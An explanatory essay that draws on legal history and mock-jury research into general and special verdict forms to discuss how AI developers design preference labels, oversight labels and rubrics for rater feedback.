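# What research on jury verdict forms teaches about eliciting human feedback for AI training

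## What is a verdict form, and how does it resemble a feedback label?

A verdict form is the document on which a jury records its decision. Some forms have space only for a conclusion, such as guilty or not guilty. Others list factual questions for the jurors to answer. American courts use both kinds, and lawyers have long disagreed about which gets better decisions from people with no legal training.

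Companies that build AI models face a similar choice. They hire raters to judge what a model produces, and they train and test the model on those judgments. A rater might pick the better of two answers or go through a checklist. Either way, someone at the company has to write the form and decide how much of the judgment to leave to the rater. In the thirteenth century, English judges and jurors were already fighting over how much the jurors should decide. Jurors and raters differ in important ways, so the legal experience is unlikely to transfer completely, but the two kinds of form are similar enough that evidence about one bears on the other.

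### A defamation case in four questions

A small case from *Diverging Decisions?* (2025), a study with mock jurors, contains most of what a verdict form has to deal with. A woman worked for two years as a man's maid, until he implied that she had stolen an expensive piece of jewellery. The jewellery later turned up in his home. When she looked for new work, he told the general manager of a country club about the alleged theft and said that her behaviour had seemed suspicious. She sued him for defamation, the legal wrong of harming a person's reputation with a false statement. Her claim came down to four questions:

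1. Did the defendant make a defamatory statement about the plaintiff?
2. Did the statement injure her?
3. Did he act with malice, or with reckless disregard for her interests?
4. Was the statement true?

Lawyers call the first three questions "elements", and the plaintiff, the person who sues, has to prove all three to win. The fourth is a defence, which the defendant has to prove. Four yes-or-no questions allow sixteen patterns of answers, and the plaintiff wins on only one of them (yes, yes, yes, no). Real defamation law is more complicated, because it varies between states and requires more of some plaintiffs, such as public officials.

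Each question also needs a standard of proof, meaning how sure a juror has to be before finding that a party has proved something. Most American civil cases use the "preponderance of the evidence", which means more likely than not. A juror who thinks the chances are exactly even on question 2 must answer no, because the plaintiff has not shown that "yes" is more likely. The same rule works against the man on question 4, where a "no" means only that he failed to show the statement was probably true, not that the juror believes it was false.

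Criminal cases use a much stricter standard, proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and courts generally refuse to put a number on it. The prosecution has to meet it for every element of the crime, a requirement that *Reaching a Verdict* (Sood, 2023) describes as constitutionally central to every jury case.

### Three forms, and who applies the law under each

With a general verdict, the jury announces only who wins and any sum of money awarded. The maid's jury would find for her and name a sum, or find for her former employer. Lipscomb (1940) wrote in *Special Verdicts Under the Federal Rules* that to reach a general verdict, jurors have to understand the law as the judge explains it, work out what happened from conflicting testimony, and apply the law to those facts. Lipscomb thought this was unreasonable to ask, even of jurors without prejudice.

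In a special verdict, the jury answers only factual questions. Rule 49(a) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, which governs civil trials in US federal courts, lets a judge require "a special written finding on each issue of fact", usually by giving the jury written questions with short answers. The judge then applies the law to the findings and decides who wins. In the maid's case, the jurors would answer four questions, and the judge would check whether the answers matched the pattern required to win.

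The result can surprise the jurors. WilmerHale's *Choosing the Right Verdict Form* (2004), a law firm's advice to trial lawyers, describes a New York case, Munafo v. Metropolitan Transportation Authority. After the trial, two jurors swore that the jury had meant the plaintiff to win and had misunderstood the legal effect of its answers. The judge let the defendants' victory stand, reasoning that the jury's job was to find facts, whatever the legal consequences.

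The third form combines the other two. Under Rule 49(b), the jury returns a general verdict together with answers to written questions, which lawyers call interrogatories. The jurors still apply the law and say who wins, but their answers let the judge check that conclusion. For example, the maid's jury might find for her but also answer that the statement was true, which would contradict the verdict. If the answers agree with each other and conflict only with the verdict, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure let the judge enter judgment according to the answers, send the jury back to reconsider, or order a new trial. If the answers also contradict one another, only the last two options remain. According to committee comments that the Alabama Judicial System publishes with its own version of the rule, John R. Brown, a federal appeals judge, was impressed by 49(a) but saw 49(b) as "nothing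 but trouble".

Whoever drafts the list of questions also settles which issues the jury will not decide, because the list can leave some out. Under the original text of Rule 49(a), which Lipscomb reprints, a party who does not object to an omission before the jury retires loses the right to a jury decision on that issue, and the judge may decide it alone. If the judge makes no finding either, the law treats the judge as having made whichever finding fits the judgment.

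Practical Law (2024), a reference service for lawyers, warns that the line between a special and a general verdict is sometimes unclear even under the federal rule. Writers on criminal trials often say "special verdict" when they mean the hybrid, in which the jury still decides who wins. Sood does so openly, and calls the pure form, which leaves that decision to the judge, the "true" special verdict.

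Lawyers choose between the forms partly for tactical reasons. A general verdict makes agreement easier because jurors can settle on a result while disagreeing about the facts behind it. But WilmerHale explain that if the judge sent the jury several legal theories and one was wrong, an appeal court may be unable to tell whether the verdict rests on that theory, and may order a whole new trial. With written findings, the court can often correct the legal mistake and apply the right rule to the facts the jury found. Experiments can test whether the form also changes who wins, and in the maid's case it did.

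### How the general verdict outlived its critics

The special verdict began as a way to protect jurors. A medieval English jury that gave a false verdict risked "attaint", a proceeding in which a second jury of twenty-four tried the first. Convicted jurors could be imprisoned, lose their goods and have their houses demolished, and Sood notes that an honest misunderstanding of the law was no excuse. Jurors therefore preferred to report the facts and leave the law to the judges, who were not eager to take that responsibility either. In land disputes, the Statute of Westminster II of 1285 barred judges from forcing jurors to state the legal conclusion, as long as the jurors set out what had happened and asked for the court's help. Jurors who volunteered a conclusion did so at their own risk.

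By the eighteenth century the procedure for a special verdict was settled. William Blackstone's *Commentaries on the Laws of England* described jurors who stated only the facts they found proved, asked the court's advice, and found for the plaintiff if the court thought those facts gave him a case, and otherwise for the defendant. The jury could still decide the whole matter itself, "at their own hazard". A passage on homicide in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Legal Papers of John Adams, volume 1* gives the working rule of the period. Juries were usually advised to return a special verdict in cases of doubt and real difficulty, but a well-advised jury would return a general verdict when the law was clear.

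By then the politics had reversed. From the late seventeenth century, English judges ordered special verdicts when they expected a jury to disagree with them, and jurors began to insist on general verdicts as a right. The best-known late example is Regina v. Dudley and Stephens, an English case of 1884 in which two shipwrecked sailors had killed and eaten a crewmate. The public admired the pair as survivors, and the court feared an acquittal, so it had the jury return only the facts, in a document that the trial judge is said to have written himself.

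Edson Sunderland, an American law professor, sharply criticized the general verdict in a 1920 article, *Verdicts, General and Special*. Sunderland argued that a general verdict combines three unknowns: the facts as the jury found them, the law as the jury understood it, and the way the jury applied the law to the facts. Nobody can later find an error in any of the three, because the compound is "incapable of being broken up into its constituent parts". Sunderland was especially harsh about the jury's grasp of the law, writing that twelve jurors can "misunderstand more law in a minute than the judge can explain in an hour". Sunderland also remarked that the general verdict survives for what it does rather than for what it is. That still holds, because a verdict that gives no reasons hides the jury's mistakes and makes the trial record look clean.

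Justice Joseph Story had already conceded in 1835 that a general verdict is "necessarily compounded of law and fact", while denying that jurors had any moral right to decide the law (Curci, *Twelve Angrier Men*, 2019).

Jerome Frank, a federal appeals judge, took up Sunderland's argument and quoted it at length in *Skidmore v. Baltimore & OR Co* (Frank, 1948). An injured worker had sued a railway that sent him to work without clearing the snow and ice under a car. The jury awarded him $30,000, and the railway complained that the trial judge had refused its request for a special verdict. Frank spent most of the opinion explaining why a special verdict was the better form, but he ruled against the railway because Rule 49 left the choice entirely to the trial judge, who could refuse "for any reason or no reason whatever". Such discretion affects how often courts use written questions. Texas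 had a system of written questions before 1913, but hardly any trials used it. After a statute made the questions compulsory on request, Lipscomb reported, practically every trial used them.

Frank also presented the best argument against written findings. Some opponents held that a decision after a trial is a single composite reaction to the witnesses, which nobody can break into parts without distorting it. On this view, a person may correctly sense that a witness is lying but be unable to list the signs. Frank thought the argument had somewhat more force against special verdicts than against findings by a judge sitting alone, because a special verdict splits the task between jury and judge, so nobody reacts to the whole. He still considered special verdicts clearly better. His opinion cites no evidence on whether whole impressions or separate findings are more accurate, and hardly any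 existed in 1948.

Learned Hand, who sat with Frank on the railway case, wanted more special verdicts in civil trials but not in criminal prosecutions, and American criminal courts still generally avoid them. A pure special verdict is constitutionally suspect in a criminal case because the jury itself has to reach the finding of guilt. Most jurisdictions don't absolutely prohibit the hybrid, but trial judges usually refuse it because they worry that a list of questions would constrain jurors who might otherwise acquit. Jurors sometimes make their own list. Sood opens with the fraud trial of Elizabeth Holmes, founder of a blood-testing company, whose jury had eleven charges to decide, nearly forty pages of legal instructions, and a form for recording only its conclusions. One juror drew up a worksheet of what each charge required, and the jurors had a court official photocopy it.

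### Preference labels and the reward model

The most familiar kind of AI feedback is the preference label. A model writes two answers to the same question, and a rater reads both and records which is better. The label is a holistic judgment because the rater makes one overall choice and gives no separate answers on its parts.

No company can hire enough raters to judge everything that a model writes during training, so developers train a second model to predict what the raters would say. This reward model gives each answer a number. A standard way to connect the numbers to the raters' choices is a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

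P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two answers, and P(A over B) is the predicted chance that a rater prefers A. Suppose the reward model scores answer A at 2.0 and answer B at 1.0. The difference is 1, exp(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 divided by 1.37 is about 0.73, so the predicted chance that a rater chooses A is about 73%. Training then adjusts the scores according to how far this prediction was from the rater's actual label. If the rater chose A, training raises A's score and lowers B's slightly, whereas if the rater chose B, it moves the scores in the opposite direction by nearly three times as much. After many thousands of labels, the developer uses the reward model in place of the raters and trains the original model to write answers that score well.

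The formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same 73 per cent, and so would the scores of two bad answers if they also differed by one point. A preference label therefore doesn't show whether an answer is good enough. A rater who has to choose between two bad answers must still pick one, whereas a jury can award the plaintiff nothing.

Sunderland's complaint applies here almost word for word. A rater who prefers A has formed a view of the facts, such as whether a medical claim is right, and applied their understanding of the company's instructions to those facts. The label records none of this. Two raters can choose A for opposite reasons, and the reward model receives identical records. The composite-reaction argument also applies. A rater may see that one answer is better but be unable to say which criterion it wins on, and a form that asks only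 about criteria would not record that preference.

### Oversight labels, rubrics and the matching forms

An oversight label records whether an AI model's output or action is acceptable, unsafe, or in need of review. The labeler judges one thing against a standard, so an oversight label is closer to a verdict than a preference label is. Developers use oversight labels to test models and train automatic filters. They can also use them to decide whether an AI agent may take an action it has proposed.

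Suppose a patient on warfarin, a blood thinner, asks an AI model whether ibuprofen is all right for back pain. The combination raises the risk of serious bleeding. The developer's rule is that a medical answer is acceptable only if it is accurate, safe and responsive to the question. These three requirements work like elements. One answer correctly explains how ibuprofen relieves pain and gives the usual dose but never mentions bleeding, so it fails on safety. Another tells the patient to see a doctor about the back pain and ignores the question about ibuprofen, so it is harmless but not responsive. A rater who can only choose "acceptable" or "unacceptable" marks both as unacceptable, and the developer doesn't learn that they failed for different reasons.

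A rubric is a list of separate criteria that a rater, or often another AI model, uses to judge an output. The three questions about the medical answer are a small rubric. The company must also decide how to combine the answers to those questions. It can require a yes on all three, as the law does with elements, or it can add up points. With one point per criterion, the answer that leaves out the bleeding risk scores two out of three, which looks respectable.

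| Verdict form | Who applies the law | Closest labelling form | Who applies the company's standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| General verdict | The jury | One overall label: a preference, or acceptable/unacceptable | The rater |
| Special verdict | The judge, using the jury's answers | Rubric answers only | The company, through a fixed rule for combining answers |
| General verdict with written questions | The jury, subject to the judge's check | Overall label plus rubric answers | The rater, subject to the company's check |

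The third row can produce the problem that Rule 49(b) deals with, since a rater may mark the ibuprofen answer acceptable and also answer that it was not safe. Much like the judge, the company can go by the rubric answers, return the item to the rater, or give it to somebody else. It needs to choose in advance, because software that keeps only the overall label will discard the contradiction without anyone noticing. The appeal lawyers' point applies to labels too. If the company later changes its definition of acceptable, it can recompute old labels from rubric answers, provided the new definition uses the same criteria, but it would have to collect holistic labels again.

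Verdict forms and labelling forms differ in several ways. Jurors deliberate together and usually have to agree on one result, while raters mostly work alone and the company pools what they record. A verdict settles one dispute, but a label helps to set scores for answers that no person will ever read, so a mistake that many raters share affects far more answers than the ones they rated. Labelling forms also tend to leave out the standard of proof. A rater who is 60 per cent sure that the ibuprofen answer is safe should tick yes under a preponderance standard and no under anything like proof beyond reasonable doubt. If the form's only question is "Is this answer safe?", each rater has to pick a standard, and the company has no record of which one.

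## Do jurors decide differently when the verdict is split into questions?

Sometimes they do. In the maid's defamation case, about three quarters of the mock jurors who only had to name a winner found for her, compared with fewer than two fifths of those who answered the four questions. An earlier experiment on similar facts found hardly any difference in who won. Experiments on criminal cases suggest that separate questions lead to more acquittals, at least for some defendants.

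Few people have tested this. In *What's So Special About General Verdicts?* (2021), Sood found only two published empirical studies of verdict format: an experiment on a civil case and a field study of real trials.

### An experiment in which the form hardly changed who won

Elizabeth Wiggins and Steven Breckler published the civil experiment in 1990. Their mock jurors watched a video of a defamation trial. Some then gave a general verdict on whether the defendant was liable (legally responsible), while others gave a special verdict by answering a set of factual questions. Afterwards the jurors rated the two parties and their cases. *Diverging Decisions?* reports that the two groups reached similar decisions on liability.

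Jurors who answered the questions awarded higher compensatory damages, the money meant to make up for the plaintiff's loss. Comparing only which side won would not have shown this difference.

Wiggins and Breckler also found that the better jurors thought of a party and its case, the more likely they were to decide for that party. One would hope to see verdicts follow opinions of the case, but the link with opinions of the person is more worrying, since a likeable plaintiff can have a weak claim.

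### The maid's case under four procedures

*Diverging Decisions?* reused Wiggins and Breckler's facts in its first experiment, but with one claim of defamation instead of two. The 412 participants were 235 unpaid volunteers, recruited through email, social media and word of mouth, and 177 people from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, who earned two dollars if they finished. The researchers dropped 145 people who failed more than one of three simple attention questions, such as where the missing jewellery turned up. The remaining 267 read a short summary of the case and the judge's instructions on a screen, and each decided alone.

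The researchers randomly assigned each juror to one of four procedures. Based on the earlier experiment, they predicted that the general and special forms would produce the same liability verdicts and that the special form would produce higher damages, but neither prediction held.

| Procedure | What each juror did | Odds of a finding for the maid, compared with the special verdict |
|---|---|---|
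| General verdict | Named the winner | 12.94 times as high |
| General verdict, reasons after | Named the winner, then wrote down the support for each side | 11.94 times as high |
| General verdict, reasons before | Wrote down the support for each side, then named the winner | 4.78 times as high |
| Special verdict | Answered the four questions and named no winner | Baseline |

Of the 71 jurors with the special verdict form, 27 (38%) gave the one pattern of answers that made the maid win. In the other three groups combined, 149 of 196 jurors (76%) found for her. She therefore won twice as often when jurors could name the winner.

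The ratios in the table look much more dramatic than the plain percentages, partly because odds are wins divided by losses. The odds were 27 to 44 (about 0.6) under the special verdict and 149 to 47 (about 3.2) in the other groups, or roughly five times as high. The table's figures also come from a statistical model that compares jurors with similar moods and similar impressions of the parties. Jurors recorded those impressions after deciding, so the decision may have influenced them. The plain percentages are safer to rely on, and they leave little doubt that the form affected jurors' decisions in this case.

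The researchers published every pattern of answers, so one can see where the claim first failed for each of the 71 jurors.

| Where the claim first failed | Jurors |
|---|---|
| Nowhere, so the maid wins | 27 |
| No defamatory statement | 23 |
| A defamatory statement, but no injury | 4 |
| A statement and an injury, but no malice or recklessness | 10 |
| All three elements, but the statement was true | 6 |
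| All three elements, with the question about truth left blank | 1 |

Malice was the hardest element to prove. Only 35 of the 71 jurors thought the plaintiff had proved malice or recklessness, so that question alone would have kept the share of verdicts in her favor below half. Jurors in the other groups had also read the judge's instructions, but their forms did not require them to decide malice separately. Some of the 71 seem to have answered each question without considering their earlier answers. Four of the 23 who found no defamatory statement still answered that "the defamatory statement" had injured her.

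Little else changed with the verdict form. Jurors were about equally confident under all four procedures and reported similar effort. Their ratings of the two sides' cases did not differ detectably either, which is perhaps the oddest result in the experiment. The special verdict group apparently thought no worse of the maid's case than the other groups did, yet most of its members gave answers that made her lose.

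The experiment detected no difference in damages, but it could easily have missed one like the difference Wiggins and Breckler saw. Only jurors who found for the maid could award her money, which left only 27 people in the special verdict group. Awards across the experiment also varied widely, from nothing to a million dollars, with a median of $30,000.

The researchers also gave the maid one of two names, Latoya Jackson or Jennifer Becker. They chose these from name databases because most women called Latoya are Black and most called Jennifer are White. They expected jurors to treat the Black plaintiff worse, and wanted to see whether writing reasons first would reduce the bias. No bias appeared in verdicts, confidence or damages, so the experiment couldn't test whether any procedure reduces it. Many jurors may not have inferred the maid's race from her name, since 118 of the 267 failed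 a later question about it.

The two groups that wrote reasons had to give legal and factual support for a finding in each direction. That is surely more work than ticking four boxes, yet they found for the maid far more often than the special verdict group did, so extra thought about the evidence probably doesn't explain that group's lower rate. The researchers treat the plain general verdict and the two versions with reasons as comparable. But the estimate for reasons first is lower than the other two, and the study compares each group only with the special verdict, so writing reasons first may still have shifted jurors modestly towards the defendant.

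Unlike jurors who gave a general verdict, those who gave a special verdict answered separate questions and could not say who should win. No group answered the questions and also chose a winner, as juries do under Rule 49(b), so we can't tell from the experiment which change mattered. An AI developer who replaces an overall label with a rubric makes the same two changes at once, and would have the same trouble explaining a sudden drop in the share of acceptable answers.

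### Criminal cases, where jurors kept the final verdict

Judges in criminal cases fear that written questions make acquittals less likely. Sood quotes a much-cited 1969 federal opinion, United States v. Spock, in which the court reversed a conviction and warned that the easiest way to reach a guilty verdict is to approach it "step by step". Juries have the power to acquit even when the prosecution has proved every element, which lawyers call nullification, but a juror who has just agreed that every element was proved may find it awkward to do so.

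Sood has since tested the idea in experiments on mock jurors, published as *Verdict Format on Trial* (Vanderbilt Law Review, 2026). Some participants gave a general verdict, while others answered a sequence of questions and then gave the verdict themselves. Sood calls the second procedure a special verdict, but it is the hybrid form, a general verdict with written questions.

*Diverging Decisions?* reports that in its first experiment, jurors who answered the questions acquitted more often, the opposite of what the judges had feared. They did not understand the law any better, which counts against one of the main arguments for questions, that they make the law easier for jurors to apply. Nepveu (2003), in *Beyond “Guilty” or “Not Guilty”*, summed up earlier research by saying that juries are good at facts and bad at law. In several studies, jurors correctly recalled about 75% of the facts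 of a case but only about half of the judge's instructions, and deliberation tended to correct their mistakes of fact and reinforce their mistakes about the instructions. Questions may not solve this problem because they can contain legal terms too. A juror who doesn't know what "malice" means in law will have the same difficulty when the word appears on a form.

At least one other experiment has changed decisions without improving comprehension, as Sood's did. *Reasoned Verdicts* (Burd and Hans, 2018) mentions a 1998 mock-jury study in which Stephan Landsman, Shari Diamond and colleagues split a trial into stages, with a separate decision at each. Splitting the trial generally did not affect comprehension, but it changed the findings on liability and the decisions about punitive damages, the money meant to punish a defendant.

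Sood's second experiment concerned a mercy killing, where sympathy might lead jurors to acquit. The general verdict made conviction for a lesser crime more likely than the questions did when the defendant was a White or Black Christian, but not when he was a Muslim. Taking the two experiments together, *Diverging Decisions?* suggests that questions may produce leniency for some defendants and not for others.

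The religious difference is troubling whichever form one prefers. If the form changes verdicts for Christian defendants but not for Muslim defendants, jurors must be treating the two groups differently under at least one form, though the pattern alone doesn't show which.

Sood's jurors also knew what they were deciding, because they gave the final verdict themselves. So questions can change verdicts even when jurors still make the overall decision. But Sood's jurors were deciding criminal guilt, which has a stricter standard of proof, so the jurors in the maid's case may not have reacted the same way.

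### Jurors who felt surer of their verdicts

Larry Heuer and Steven Penrod's 1994 field study is the main evidence from real trials. Jurors who received what the researchers called a special verdict form appreciated it. *Diverging Decisions?* reports that they were also more likely than other jurors to feel they had reached a correct decision.

Heuer and Penrod did not assign the forms in an experiment, so trials with special forms may have differed from other trials in ways that also affected how jurors felt. For instance, a judge might choose written questions for a case whose issues are easy to separate, and jurors could find such a case easier with any form.

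Even a perfect experiment on jurors' feelings would not show whether their verdicts were right. Jurors who answer a list of questions can feel better informed because they understand the case better, or because filling in each box gives them visible progress through a confusing task. Jurors in the maid's case were about equally confident under forms that produced very different results, and those results can't all have been equally sound.

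The same problem arises when a company asks raters which labelling form they prefer. Their answers are useful, since tired or irritated raters are likely to do poor work, but they can't replace checking the labels.

### Why might the questions have hurt the maid?

The most popular account of how jurors think is the "story model", which the psychologists Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed in the 1980s and 1990s. In the version Burd and Hans describe, each juror builds a story of what happened while listening to the evidence, checks it for contradictions and compares it with other possible stories. In the jury room, jurors argue over their stories until they settle on the one that accounts for most of the facts. They then pick the verdict that best fits that story.

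The maid's case is easy to follow as a story. Her employer wrongly suspected her of stealing jewellery, it turned up in his own house, and he damaged her chances of another job anyway. A juror who only has to name the winner can use that story to find for her. The special verdict form splits the case into separate questions, including one about malice that the story does not obviously answer.

People often cite Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiment to argue that splitting the verdict into questions does harm. Mock jurors reviewed the same evidence either in story order or grouped by legal issue. Those who reviewed it in story order were more confident, and their decisions better matched the weight of the evidence. Judging the evidence item by item also lowered confidence. Burd and Hans liken this to answering a list of questions and count the result in favour of general verdicts.

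The resemblance is only partial. Pennington and Hastie changed the order in which people received the evidence. The maid's jurors all read the same kind of summary, and only the form at the end differed, by which time they had presumably built their stories. If the questions had disrupted their thinking as issue order did, we would also expect the special verdict group to be less confident, and it was not. The model helps explain why so many jurors with a general verdict found for the maid, but it gives little reason to think they were right. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors remember evidence better when it supports their verdict, and sometimes "remember" supporting facts that nobody presented.

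Another explanation is that jurors didn't know what effect their answers would have. Wiggins and Breckler argued that a special verdict is more likely to be biased against one party when the jury doesn't know the legal consequences of its answers. *Diverging Decisions?* says that its jurors probably didn't know these consequences. A juror might have wanted the maid to win and doubted only the malice, without realising that a single "no" would make her lose. The jurors in the Munafo case swore that they had misunderstood the effect of their answers in this way.

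But nobody asked the mock jurors who they thought had won, and the researchers suggest future studies should. The form also gave a clue about who had won, because it instructed jurors who answered yes, yes, yes and no to award damages.

The published patterns allow a rough check. Fifteen jurors fell one answer short of a finding for the maid, and one more left the last question blank. If all sixteen meant her to win, her share would rise from 38% to 61%, still well below the 76% in the other groups. Adding the nine jurors who fell two answers short would bring it to 73%. Misunderstanding could therefore account for a good part of the gap, but it could account for all of it only if even people who answered half the questions against the maid wanted her to win. Some jurors probably did change their minds about the case, or at least noticed a weakness they would otherwise have missed.

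Neither explanation accounts for why Wiggins and Breckler found no gap in liability, but the number of claims might. Their jurors heard two claims of defamation, and Wiggins and Breckler suspected that two biases had cancelled out. The large number of questions could have hurt the plaintiff, while the emphasis on several legal claims could have hurt the defendant. The maid had only one claim, so the questions would have hurt her case without a second claim to offset the effect.

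This is plausible, but it is a guess based on comparing two experiments that also differed in other ways. Wiggins and Breckler showed jurors a video in 1990, while jurors in the later experiment read a summary online. A proper test would give some jurors one claim and others two, and keep everything else the same.

### Which side do separate questions favour?

Lawyers have argued both that special verdicts favour the defence and that they favour the plaintiff, though the first view is more common. Burd and Hans explain that the plaintiff needs a specific finding on every issue, so each extra question is another chance to lose. They also note that a plaintiff with several claims, or several legal theories behind one claim, may gain from having each considered separately.

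David Lombardero, writing in the mid-1990s, disagreed with the usual view. He argued that general verdicts often favour defendants because special verdicts restrict a jury's ability to reject "collectively improbable multiple-element claims". Suppose a juror finds each part of the maid's claim slightly more likely than not but doubts that all the parts are true together. The juror can reject the claim as a whole under a general verdict, but has to say yes to each part under a special verdict, so the maid wins. Lombardero also thought that the order of the questions would affect the outcome.

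Kevin Clermont, another legal scholar, argues that jurors shouldn't weigh the claim as a whole. Judges tell jurors to apply the standard of proof to each element, and Clermont reads the law as requiring nothing more. If he is right, the juror in Lombardero's example who rejects the whole claim has made a legal mistake, and the special verdict prevents it. More experiments can't resolve this part of the disagreement, because Lombardero and Clermont differ over what the jury is supposed to decide.

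Experiments can show the direction of an effect, and in the maid's case it was the opposite of what Lombardero's argument predicts. He assumes that jurors giving a general verdict add up their doubts about each element and hold the total against the plaintiff. But three quarters of the maid's jurors found for her when they gave a general verdict, so few of them can have been doing that. Wiggins and Breckler's result is weak evidence for either side, because liability findings didn't differ and the only difference, in damages, favored the plaintiff.

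The two views may fit different cases. Half the jurors rejected one element of the maid's claim when asked about it directly. Separate questions expose that kind of weakness, which helps the defence. If jurors instead have moderate doubts about every element, separate questions could hide the accumulated doubt and help the plaintiff, as Lombardero predicted. None of these experiments varied the evidence in a way that would test this, but practising lawyers seem to hold a similar view. *Diverging Decisions?* reports that 65% of plaintiffs' lawyers and 59% of defence lawyers in Sood's research said the effect depends on the case, while those who took a side thought special verdicts generally favour the defence.

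A company that switches from one overall label to a rubric should expect the same uncertainty. If raters tend to overlook the bleeding risk in the ibuprofen answer, a separate question about safety will probably lead to more rejections. If an answer is slightly doubtful on accuracy, safety and responsiveness, a rater could hesitantly pass it on all three questions but would have rejected it when judging it as a whole.

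### When nobody knows the right verdict

We can't tell from the experiment whether the drop from 76% to 38% made the verdicts better or worse, because the case has no known right answer. People who think juries are too easily moved by sympathy will say that the questions made people careful, while those who sympathise with the maid will say that she lost a verdict she should have won.

The researchers describe the evidence as fairly ambiguous and suggest that each side might be expected to win about half the time. By that standard, the special verdict did better in this experiment, since its 38% is 12 points from an even split and the 76% in the other groups is 26 points away. The researchers nevertheless worry that special verdicts are unfair to plaintiffs. Their second experiment supports this worry more strongly, because deliberating groups with a list of questions hardly ever found for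 the maid.

An even split is a poor standard for judging these verdicts, because a tie on any element goes against the plaintiff. If the maid's evidence on malice was balanced, and every juror recognized this and followed the law, none would have found for her. In that case both kinds of group favored her too much, and the general-verdict groups were much further off. If she did prove malice, the special-verdict groups were further off. The percentages are the same in either case, so they don't show which verdict form was more accurate.

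Researchers have also evaluated juries by asking whether the judge who presided over a trial agrees with the verdict. Burd and Hans point out that American judges agree with a substantial majority of jury verdicts, and that the strength of the evidence predicts verdicts better than anything else does. They take this as a sign that juries are generally sound, and they recommend keeping general verdicts until there is good evidence that requiring reasons does more good than harm. These findings are a fair reply to people who think juries decide at random. But judge and jury can both be wrong, especially when they have heard the same misleading witness, and a high rate of agreement under general verdicts doesn't show that another form would do worse.

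Testing for bias avoids some of these problems. If jurors treat Latoya Jackson and Jennifer Becker differently on identical evidence, something has gone wrong, and researchers can tell without knowing who should win. But a verdict form could pass that test by making jurors equally mistaken about both women.

The direct solution is to write cases that do have a right answer. Researchers could give some jurors a version of the maid's case with clear proof of malice, such as a letter in which her employer admits he knew she was innocent and meant to ruin her. Other jurors would get a version in which he honestly and reasonably believed she had stolen. A good form should produce more findings for the maid in the first version and fewer in the second. Researchers need both versions, because a form that merely made everyone favour the defendant would look excellent if they tested it only on cases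 the maid should lose.

AI developers can do this more easily than courts can. They can plant two answers in a rater's ordinary work, one that leaves out the bleeding risk and one that gives the warning properly, and count the rater's mistakes on each under both forms. But if the flaws in the planted answers are obvious, the results may not show much about how raters handle borderline answers, where the choice of form probably matters most.

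## Can written questions guide jurors and leave the verdict to them?

The jurors who tried Elizabeth Holmes in 2021 and 2022 spent eighteen weeks in court and heard more than thirty witnesses. After fourteen hours of deliberation, they asked to take the judge's instructions home, and the judge refused. Their verdict form didn't help either, so they worked through a photocopied checklist one of them had made, and convicted Holmes on four of the eleven counts. Sood thinks the episode is typical, because jurors usually try hard and the procedure hinders them.

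The checklist split each charge into parts, as a special verdict does, but the jurors kept their answers private and announced only the verdict. Judges in New Zealand, England and parts of Australia now often write a similar document for juries, called a question trail in New Zealand and a route to verdict in England. Experiments suggest that it helps jurors apply the law if they use it, but there is much less evidence that it leads to better verdicts.

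### A slap, and six questions

New Zealand's judges publish model question trails for common charges. In one, *Male assaults female where self-defence is raised* (Courts of New Zealand), a fictional Mr Smith is accused of slapping a Ms Jones. Every question contains the words "are you sure that", which the table shows once, at the top.

| Are you sure that... | If no | If yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Mr Smith is male and Ms Jones is female? | Not guilty | Go to 2 |
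| 2. he knew she was female? | Not guilty | Go to 3 |
| 3. he slapped her on or about 26 June 2019? | Not guilty | Go to 4, or to 6 if he doesn't claim self-defence |
| 4. given what he believed was happening, he was not defending himself? | Go to 5 | Go to 6 |
| 5. the force was not reasonable in the circumstances as he believed them to be? | Not guilty | Go to 6 |
| 6. he slapped her intentionally? | Not guilty | Guilty |

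Suppose Smith says that Jones picked up a glass and that he thought she was about to throw it, while Jones says she was clearing the table. Nobody disputes the answer to question 1, so the judge can tell the jury to skip it. The judge can also leave out question 2, because judges ask it only if some evidence suggests that Smith didn't know. Smith admits the slap, so the answer to question 3 is yes.

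The jurors must decide what Smith believed when he slapped Jones. If they think he may have expected the glass to hit him, they can't be sure that he was not defending himself, and they answer no to question 4. That doesn't acquit him, because he may have overreacted. If they think a slap may have been a reasonable way to stop someone from throwing a glass, they also answer no to question 5 and find him not guilty. If the jurors are instead sure that Jones had put the glass down and Smith knew it, they will probably answer yes to question 4 and go straight to question 6.

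Questions 4 and 5 are awkward to read because the prosecution has to disprove self-defence. A juror who wasn't sure would have no right answer to a simpler question, such as "Was he defending himself?", but should answer no to "Are you sure that he was not?" According to *A guide to the question trails*, also from the Courts of New Zealand, the drafters chose "Are you sure" to make jurors apply the standard of proof each time, and put the "no" answer first to reflect the presumption of innocence. A labelling form that asks only "Is this answer safe?" could instead ask "Are you sure that this answer is safe?"

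The trail also prints the consequence of every answer, so Smith's jurors can see that a "no" to question 5 acquits him. The maid's jurors weren't shown the consequences of their answers, and some of them may have made her lose without meaning to.

The same two questions about self-defence can lead to different results depending on the charge. The Judicial Commission of New South Wales's *Self-defence* suggests that judges ask whether the prosecution has proved that the accused did not believe the act was necessary, and whether it has proved that the response was unreasonable. For most charges, a yes to either question defeats the defence. In a murder trial, a yes to the first means the accused is guilty of murder if the prosecution has proved everything else. A no to the first and a yes to the second means the accused is guilty only of manslaughter, and two noes mean acquittal on both charges.

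### From optional help to standard practice

Question trails are now common in New Zealand. Yvette Tinsley, who has studied the country's jury reforms, said in Victoria University of Wellington's *Verdict on jury reforms* that a district court trial without such guidance would be rare. She described the aim as making jurors "purely factfinders". That goes a little too far, since the jury still has to make a judgment, even though the trail identifies which one. Question 5 is whether force was reasonable, and no witness can settle that.

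Under England's rules of criminal procedure, judges should give legal directions "orally and, as a general rule, in writing as well". *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the handbook English judges use when directing juries, describes written directions and routes to verdict as the norm. Judges must still read the directions aloud. In a 2021 case, the Court of Appeal found a direction deficient because the judge had given it to the jury only in writing.

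Written questions can also spread a mistake. In an English appeal summarised by Casemine, a legal database, a convicted defendant argued that the route to verdict had required the defence to prove that his force was reasonable. If he was right, every juror had the same wrong question throughout the deliberations. English judges show their drafts to the lawyers on both sides first, partly to catch such mistakes.

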